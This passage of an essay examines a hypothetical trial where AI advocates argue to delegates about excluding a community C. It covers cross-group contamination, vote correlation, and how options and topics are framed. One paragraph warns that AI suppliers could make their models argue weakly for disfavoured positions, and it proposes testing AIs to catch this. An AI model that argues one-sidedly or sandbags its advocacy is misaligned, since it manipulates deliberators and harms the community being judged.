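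**The groups talk to each other.** Delegates eat together and talk between sessions, and Westwood's results suggest that they will persuade one another. A delegate who had just talked to the AI arguing for exclusion could repeat its arguments to someone who was supposed to hear neither side. The organizers could reduce this by assigning whole delegations of 25 people to the same group, but people in one delegation tend to think alike. If the correlation between their votes was 0.05, the variance of each group's result would be 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 times as large. The interval for the 11-point difference would then run from about −1 to 23, and the organizers couldn't rule out that hearing both sides had no effect.

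**The advocates are unequal.** Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the most persuasive AIs could decide which positions their models will argue for. C might then get a weak defense from a model that argues strongly for C's critics. Before the trial, the organizers could have each AI argue for and against several other unpopular communities, and reject any AI that argued much less persuasively for them than against them.

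**Whoever chooses the options influences the result.** Suppose 38 of every 100 delegates who heard both sides choose exclusion when the only alternative is to leave C alone. If they could also choose to let C keep its share on condition that its children may leave, perhaps only 12 would still choose exclusion. Most of the 38 would then have chosen exclusion because they wanted to do something for the children. The organizers could test for this by randomly assigning delegates different versions of the question, and C should have a say in which versions they use.

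Framing also includes the choice of topic. Palomo Hernández notes that in the Habermas Machine experiments, an AI generated questions from the designers' examples, and the designers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. A question about C might never have reached the participants. In the settlement case, by contrast, somebody decided that the delegates should judge C but not their own communities. Palomo Hernández argues that everything in a democracy should be open to challenge, including the procedure. C should therefore be able to dispute that decision before the trial begins and ask the delegates to apply the same test to themselves.
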